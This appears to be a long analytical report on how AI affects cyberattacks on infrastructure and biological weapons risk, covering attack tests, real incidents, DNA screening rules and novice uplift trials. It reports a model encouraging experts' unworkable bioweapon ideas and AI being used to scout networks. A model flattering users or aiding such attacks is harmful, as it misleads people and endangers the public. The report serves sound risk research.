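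The formula applies only if nobody attacks before the fix is public. With a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, the exposure starts as soon as an attacker finds it, and installing updates quickly does not help. Flaws that someone has found but not yet reported are a related danger. In May 2026, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws to maintainers, and anyone with a similar model might find them independently. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

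### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple model of cyberattacks, greater investment by both sides favours the attacker when both find few software flaws, and favours the defender once both find nearly all of them. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

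A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the attacker and defender search independently and are equally likely to find any given flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has not fixed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws open to attack if the defender fixes all it finds | Flaws open to attack if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
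| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |

In the middle column, better searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later, as Garfinkel and Dafoe found. In the last column, it helps only the attacker, because every improvement in search leaves more flaws open to attack as long as defenders fix no more than half of what they find. The slow repair of open-source software therefore matters more to the argument than the number of flaws found.

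The assumption that the two sides search independently also matters, because sides that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws. This helps whichever side searches first, which is the argument for giving defenders early access. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and if defenders miss 1 per cent of a thousand flaws, ten remain.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, whereas an attacker has to wait for the product and often sees less of the code. A company that owns its software can also fix it without waiting for volunteers. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and proposing fixes, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises an expert meeting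 in July 2025 at which one participant expected defenders to close flaws at a speed and scale that attackers could not match. In that case, attackers might turn to deceiving people instead, and the same participant thought defences against deception were much weaker.

But attackers can act on a finding at once and accept that many attempts will fail, while defenders have to test a fix to make sure it does not break anything. The attendees at the 2025 meeting thought that regulation, integration costs and the volume of alerts slowed defenders more than any limit of the technology. According to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's 2026 review by the trade association techUK, the agency thinks that finding and manually patching every flaw cannot keep pace with machines. The agency wants developers to build software that rules out whole classes of flaw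 from the start.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by target. A browser company has skilled staff and can send a fix to most of its users within days. A small water utility may run the same controllers for decades, with no security staff and no easy time to switch them off. AI could make the browser safer and the utility less safe in the same year. The NCSC expects a similar divide, in which well-resourced organisations gain most and those with old technology become more attractive targets.

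### Tests on industrial systems

Operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, has long been harder to attack than office networks, partly because each plant is different and few hackers know the machines. Two security companies tested whether AI removes that obstacle. Both sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results.

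Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, built a mock factory in its laboratory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. It gave frontier models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In the final test, they took control of the arm and moved it. One run took just over 16 minutes from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another route.

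The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer might. The test is therefore stronger evidence about speed and expertise than about new kinds of attack. It also leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. The models paused for human approval before anything moved, and a laboratory has no operators who might notice a fault and switch to manual control.

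The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models built successful plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Both figures measure the same planning task, so the gap reflects a difference between the models, which Frenos has not named.

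The 90 per cent figure in Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* is a score for attack plans. According to the article, the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos said that its research did not show models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. Only 2,520 of the study's 16,980 tests were attempts at a complete plan, and most of the rest were single decisions.

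The open-weight results are relevant to how long the present limits will last. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts, outperforming three of the models that Frenos placed at the frontier, while the best American one succeeded in 5.2 per cent. Once people have downloaded a model, the company that released it can no longer withdraw it, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

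### From preparation to physical damage

One real intrusion shows how an attack on industrial systems can fail partway. In May 2026, Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management system at a water utility as a possible route to the equipment. Help Net Security reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls. Here too, the AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed but produced no new method of attack.

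In August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are small industrial computers that operate machines. The agencies said that attackers were using AI-generated programs against PLCs in US sectors such as energy, water and manufacturing. They judged that the attackers probably aimed to scout the systems, develop capabilities and prepare for later disruption.

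Cyberattacks have also caused physical disruption in 2026. Within six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI, according to Help Net Security. TechRadar reports that one of the attacks, in July, hit 30 community water systems in Minnesota and showed signs of Iranian involvement.

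AI may still have contributed to some of the attacks on US water systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reported that the kind of device covered by the August warning had played a key part in those attacks. The shared target doesn't show that the attackers used AI, and suspected Iranian hackers had studied such controllers long before AI could help them.

The damage was limited. Some American towns advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, and the shutdown of the British plant did not affect the country's wider electricity supply. In October, hackers raised the temperature in some refrigeration units at French supermarkets above 50°C, and retailers had to throw away food. Eastern Eye reported a second wave of suspected attacks in several European countries in November. Neither Eastern Eye nor Yeni Şafak, which also covered the French attacks,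 attributed the attacks to AI.

A catastrophe would require attackers to disrupt many plants at once, or to keep essential services down for weeks. Differences between plants make that hard, since an attack that works on one may fail on another. AI could weaken this protection by adapting the attack to each plant. Booz Allen's models adapted in a similar way when one approach failed, but no published test has examined whether AI can do this across many defended plants.

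### Official forecasts

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). They were concerned that frontier models would pose a greater risk than organisations had planned for. Several AI-assisted attacks were already public by then, though the headline may suggest that none had yet happened.

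The NCSC's forecasts are more specific and have become more serious. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the agency said AI tools would "highly likely" enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to break into systems. In June 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In its annual review on 3 November, the agency called it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals would use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure, such as power stations, airports and hospitals.

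The November forecast used "highly likely", which in British intelligence assessments conventionally means a chance of about 80 to 90 per cent. But one ransomware attack on one hospital could make that forecast true, even if the AI made little difference to the outcome. The June forecast is more relevant to catastrophe because it describes a much larger event, though it calls that event only "likely".

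The NCSC's caseload suggests caution about how much AI has changed cyberattacks so far. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. techUK adds that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. Horne still expects incidents to rise, because AI lets attackers find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale.

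## What stands in the way of a biological attack, and what AI could change

AI agents can carry out most stages of a cyberattack because those stages take place on computers. A biological attack also requires living material, a laboratory, people who can work in it and a way to spread what they make. Attackers have to get past seven barriers: intent, knowledge, materials, hands-on skill, production, delivery and secrecy.

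Once a group intends to attack, its chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each of the other six barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 20 per cent chance of passing each barrier once it has passed the ones before. Its chance of passing all six is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. If AI removed one barrier, the chance would rise fivefold, to about 1 in 3,000. If AI raised the chance at every barrier from 20 to 40 per cent, the overall chance would rise 64-fold, to about 1 in 240. Modest help at every barrier can therefore increase the risk more than removing one barrier entirely. Likewise, a control that halves the chance of obtaining materials halves the chance of the whole attack succeeding. The calculation treats every failure as final, but a patient group can try again.

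### Where AI could help an attacker

AI probably affects intent least. Few people want to kill, though a chatbot could encourage someone who already does. Some people might also consider an attack they would otherwise have dismissed if they believed attacks had become easy.

Knowledge is the barrier that AI lowers most directly. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that he sees a stark difference between typing one question to get a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces alone, probably without success. He was disagreeing with sceptics of early chatbots, who argued that anyone could find the same information with a search engine.

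Materials are harder for AI to supply. It might help a buyer disguise an order, but someone still has to provide the materials. Governments restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens, but the restrictions sometimes fail. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the US Defense Department for years shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries.

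Production means making enough of an agent and keeping it potent until use. AI can advise on this, as it does in legitimate industry, but the group still needs equipment and time. A contagious agent would require less production because it multiplies in its victims.

Researchers have studied delivery less than production. Most tests of AI models measure whether the models can guide someone through making a pathogen, and Götting says that researchers understand the operational side less well. AI agents already handle logistics competently in some fields, so they could plausibly help with planning.

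AI could make secrecy either easier or harder. A group that replaces some of its specialists with AI has fewer members who might talk to the police. But if it uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model may have a record of the conversations. Detection is already weak. Homeland Security Newswire notes that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone discovered them by accident.

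### Three programmes and the barriers they met

Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill. In the early 1990s, the cult tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released what it made in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these attacks. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, and described repeated failures to obtain, produce and spread an effective agent. The anthrax it released was a harmless vaccine strain. The police learned of these attacks only later, so police intervention does not explain why they failed.

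The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured 50. David Manheim told Transformer that the cult's members had not worked out where and how to release the gas, and the article says that their original plan could have killed hundreds or possibly thousands. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed some of Aum's mistakes, but others came from poor equipment and workmanship.

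Whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001 faced fewer barriers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent them alone. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, so the case against him rests partly on other evidence. If the FBI is right, his job had already given him the knowledge, materials and skill, and AI would have added little. The post was a poor way to reach large numbers of people, which helped limit the deaths to five.

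Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet Union founded in the 1970s, overcame every barrier to a biological attack short of using the weapons in war. It belonged to a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Biopreparat is evidence that biological weapons can work at scale, but it had a superpower's budget and nearly two decades to work.

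In these three cases, the barriers stopped an organised group that lacked the right expertise and only slowed a state. They did not stop an expert working in a well-equipped laboratory, if the FBI identified the right man. The dispute about AI is largely over whether it could bring a group like Aum closer to having the expert's capabilities.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as recognising an unhealthy cell culture by sight. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made it central to her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She argues that this skill belongs to teams as much as to individuals, spreading when people work together and fading when they separate. When Soviet officials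 moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, written procedures were not enough, and the staff needed years and experienced colleagues to make the process work.

Ouagrham-Gormley also found that secrecy hinders the work it is meant to protect. Soviet security rules slowed specialists down by keeping them from discussing problems with one another. A small clandestine group would have the same difficulty, with far less money and fewer people to learn from.

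People who worry about AI reply that much of the knowledge called tacit is only scattered. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: knowledge that people could write down but have not, bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, and knowledge that exists only within a community. A model trained on a vast number of papers, manuals and online discussions may bring together much of the scattered knowledge. It can also troubleshoot, as in Amodei's comparison with technical support. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

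That result is impressive but covers only part of the skill. Whoever wrote the questions had already noticed the fault and described it clearly, which a beginner may be unable to do. In a 2025 trial in a real laboratory, AI gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core tasks, although Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports signs that it helped modestly with work involving tacit knowledge. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Even if better models gave correct advice, novices might still be unable to carry it out.

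Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are also a limited guide to the future. None of those scientists had an adviser that could answer questions at any hour, so their history cannot show how much one would have helped. State programmes also wanted reliable weapons in large quantities, whereas a terrorist might accept a crude weapon that works once. Her evidence is strongest against the idea that instructions alone are enough. It is weaker on instructions combined with patient correction, and weaker still on laboratory robots that could do the handling themselves.

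### Novices with chatbots, experts with design tools

Chatbots and biological design tools raise different concerns. A chatbot could help a novice repeat something that scientists already know how to do. A biological design tool is an AI model that is trained on biological data and proposes new proteins, genes or genomes. It could help an expert make something that does not yet exist. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots would mainly increase the number of people able to cause harm, while design tools would raise the maximum harm a capable actor could cause.

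| | Chatbots | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | More people can repeat known work | Experts can make something new |
| Skill needed to use them | Little | Considerable specialist training |
| Usual form of access | Mostly through a company's service | Mostly open-source software |
| Barrier most affected | Knowledge | The limits of existing science |

Design tools are useful because biological experiments are slow. Before 2020, determining the three-dimensional structure of one protein could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures. But its results mean little to people outside the field. A Transformer reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could not do much with the result.

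This difficulty protects against novices only while people have to operate the tools themselves. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, expects researchers to send their questions to AI agents, which will choose the right specialist tools, run them and explain the results in plain language. Such an agent would give novices access to both kinds of AI, but it would not give them an expert's ability to judge designs, or a laboratory in which to test them.

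Dividing people into novices and experts leaves out those with some training who are stuck on a particular problem. They may gain more from AI than either group. Someone who has the equipment and most of the skill but lacks one piece of knowledge could succeed once AI supplies it, while a complete beginner would fail at the next barrier. This is a reason not to read too much into results from beginners, good or bad.

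### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, reported the first working viral genomes that an AI model had written in full. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. The team used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA much as language models are trained on text, and started from a well-studied bacteriophage that infects *E. coli*. It tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Some of them outgrew the natural virus in laboratory competitions, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. One reason for such research is to treat infections that resist antibiotics.

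The result shows that a model can write a complete, working genome that is more than a copy of an existing one, but not that it can do the same for a virus that infects people. The original bacteriophage has only 11 genes, scientists have studied it for decades, and the researchers could test a design by checking whether it killed harmless bacteria. A virus that infects people has to enter human cells, withstand an immune system and, to cause an epidemic, spread from person to person. No simple laboratory test measures all of that. The developers of Evo also left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data.

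About 95 per cent of the designs did not work, and only experiments could show which ones did. An attacker with similar odds would need a capable laboratory and a safe way to run hundreds of tests, so the design tool would still leave them with difficult laboratory work. Better models may raise the success rate, but however good a design looked on a computer, the attacker would have no safe way to test whether it spreads among people.

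A biological design produced by AI is only data until someone turns it into DNA. Most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check what they are making, but AI may produce dangerous sequences that do not look like any known threat.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Scientists have ordered custom DNA for decades to develop medicines and study genes, but it is dual-use, meaning that it can also serve harmful ends. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening of DNA orders to the alarm after scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002. In 2017, another team reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from DNA bought for about $100,000. Both teams were experts, but their work showed that locking up samples of a virus does not fully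 control access to it.

To screen an order, the supplier first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a concerning match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to fill the order. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in *The Scientist*. He writes that many suppliers follow a common protocol through an industry consortium, but nothing forces the rest to join. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a company that skips it may win customers from one that does not.

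Screening that compares sequences with known threats can miss a dangerous sequence that looks different. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work the same way. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their partners reported in the journal *Science* that screening programs had missed many toxins redesigned in this way. After software updates, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team ran the tests on computers and did not make the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous. The work did show that developers can repair screening software once they know about a flaw.

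American officials had been trying for some time to base DNA screening on what sequences do rather than what they resemble. The US health department (HHS, 2023) recommended expanding screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as methods improved. A later federal standard was due to make that change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised companies.

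In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories warned that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons from people who would use them. The AI executives have an interest in this remedy, because the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA companies rather than on AI developers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes. But leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed the letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

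### The US rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA, which are made up of units called nucleotides. The policy replaces a 2024 framework that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump had ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework in May 2025.

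The earlier framework already made buying from compliant suppliers a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Coverage that presents the new policy as a change from voluntary to compulsory screening is therefore only partly right. The larger change is in how the government checks compliance, as explained in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. The table's details of the 2024 screening length come from guidance by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

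| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of the same funding |
| Length of sequence screened | Every stretch of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers' own statements | Suppliers need certification and must use screening systems that a federal agency has verified |
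| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Verified screeners must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screening systems. It will also write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers with trial orders. Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules may lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

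The rules on benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, cover DNA production that checks on mail orders cannot catch, but they apply only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*, gives objections from three specialists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for these but does not require them to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he finds important wording vague and fears that someone could spread purchases across several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

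NTI objects mainly to the policy's scope, which excludes private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that serves both private and federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. This is a serious gap for premise 3 of the strategic argument, since a terrorist group is unlikely to seek federal research funding. The policy protects against such a group mainly if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers.

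Foreign suppliers create another gap. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and a customer refused in one country could try another. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could still spread abroad, because foreign companies want access to the US market. That incentive is weaker for companies with few American customers.

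Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, does not expect complete coverage soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), its staff set targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. If, for example, 80 per cent of suppliers screened and their checks stopped nine dangerous orders in ten, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, while a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would never fail at this barrier.

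Even perfect screening would leave other routes open, because people can alter organisms without ordering DNA made from scratch. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

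## Evidence on whether AI helps people misuse biology

No AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known, and researchers cannot stage one to measure how much AI would help. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, even making the components of a weapon for such a study would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Microsoft scientists who redesigned toxins to test DNA screening software were warned that making the designs might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

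Researchers have therefore studied activities that resemble parts of an attack. Written tests resemble an attack least, because they measure only knowledge. Laboratory trials with harmless materials come closer. Company records show what people have tried to do with AI, although none of those people is a known attacker. Forecasters try to judge the whole path from intent to epidemic, but they have little data.

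### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about solving problems in laboratory work. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, SecureBio wrote the questions so that people should not be able to find the answers online. Many include images, and many require tacit knowledge.

SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading virologists, who averaged about 22 per cent. Hindustan Times reports that by spring 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. SecureBio tracks results from nine companies over more than three years and finds that scores on biology tests are still rising.

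Test-takers must pick out every correct statement in a list to get a question right, so the experts' low average does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would answer correctly about once in 32 attempts.

Scores from different models are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, covers only the 107 questions that need no images in a 279-question version of the test. Refusals also complicate comparisons. When SecureBio tested a model before its release, it compared the results with those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, which had each refused 35 to 90 per cent of the questions in two related tests. A low raw score may therefore reflect a model's safeguards, and anyone who got past them could still use the model's knowledge.

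When models scored poorly on such tests, developers could be reassured that the models couldn't teach anyone the answers. METR points out that developers have lost this reassurance now that models outperform experts. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and doesn't test whether anyone could act on the answers.

### Novices working on a computer

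In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether untrained people could use the knowledge in AI models. The study was a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, a US company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

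| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task from ABC-Bench, a biology test for AI agents | 16.7% | 77.8% | No score |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No score |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' overall accuracy more than tripled with AI, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, but they still got most answers wrong. The paper reports that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The written results come from only ten people, so a few unusually capable or careful participants could have shifted them.

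Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. This shows that AI can more than make up for a lack of training in an exam, but not that the novices had learned to do a virologist's work.

The long design task was the only one that showed no gain from AI. Both groups received the published paper containing the key information, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI helped on the other tasks partly by helping participants find the right source. However, the evidence from this task is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

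The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices using them scored 25.3 per cent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers but lacked the knowledge to do it well, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices might therefore gain more from AI as they learn to trust good advice, or as AI agents do more of the work.

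When novices answering test questions with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste weeks of work.

The study's claim about safeguards needs more caution. According to its abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, but Zhang and colleagues counted everyone whose written responses gave no sign of difficulty. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and others may have asked nothing that a model should refuse.

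### Trained biologists and specialised tools

Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Hindustan Times that AI may be more likely to help people with an advanced degree in biology than to help novices. In Anthropic's own tests, experts with doctorates who used its models worked much faster and wrote better experimental plans than those with only the internet. But every plan contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail.

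In another test, Anthropic asked biologists to use its Mythos model to plan a catastrophic biological agent. Evaluators found flaws in even the best plans, and one evaluator said Mythos had suggested steps that would guarantee failure. The model also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. These errors are only partly reassuring, because a competent scientist with a laboratory might find and correct them, and a written exercise can't show how long that would take.

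*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested AI agents based on seven models on choosing biological design tools and carrying out simple tasks with two of them. Many of the models scored around 80 per cent when they only had to match a tool to a function, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. The agents could operate both tools, though not reliably. Developers' safeguards often blocked requests that involved viruses.

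These results support Richard Moulange's prediction that agents will let more people use design tools, but the results cover only the first steps. Lee and colleagues also found that giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably improve its work, so even a knowledgeable user may struggle to tell what help the agent needs.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The test closest to physical work is a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only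 the internet.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block requests and answers judged dangerous. The trial therefore tested what the models could do rather than how well safeguards worked.

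| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row shows the main measure, which the team chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. But only nine people succeeded, so this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

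The team chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish, many more than did. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility that AI slightly hindered people, but it makes a very large average benefit from these models unlikely. The team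 chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices produced a virus. Five in the internet group did so without AI, which gives researchers a baseline for measuring future uplift. However, all of them had a working laboratory and materials that someone else had bought.

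The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, acquire anything suspicious or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the team had simplified some of the work. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask another person for help or study the tasks outside their sessions, and a determined group could work for far longer than the trial's eight weeks. The trial also used only harmless material, so it did not test how people would cope with a pathogen that could kill them.

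The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and Sentinel Bio both helped to fund the trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main measure in advance. Both facts limit the scope for bias.

### Why the models helped so little

How people used the models may partly explain the result. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show physical techniques that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in AI, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

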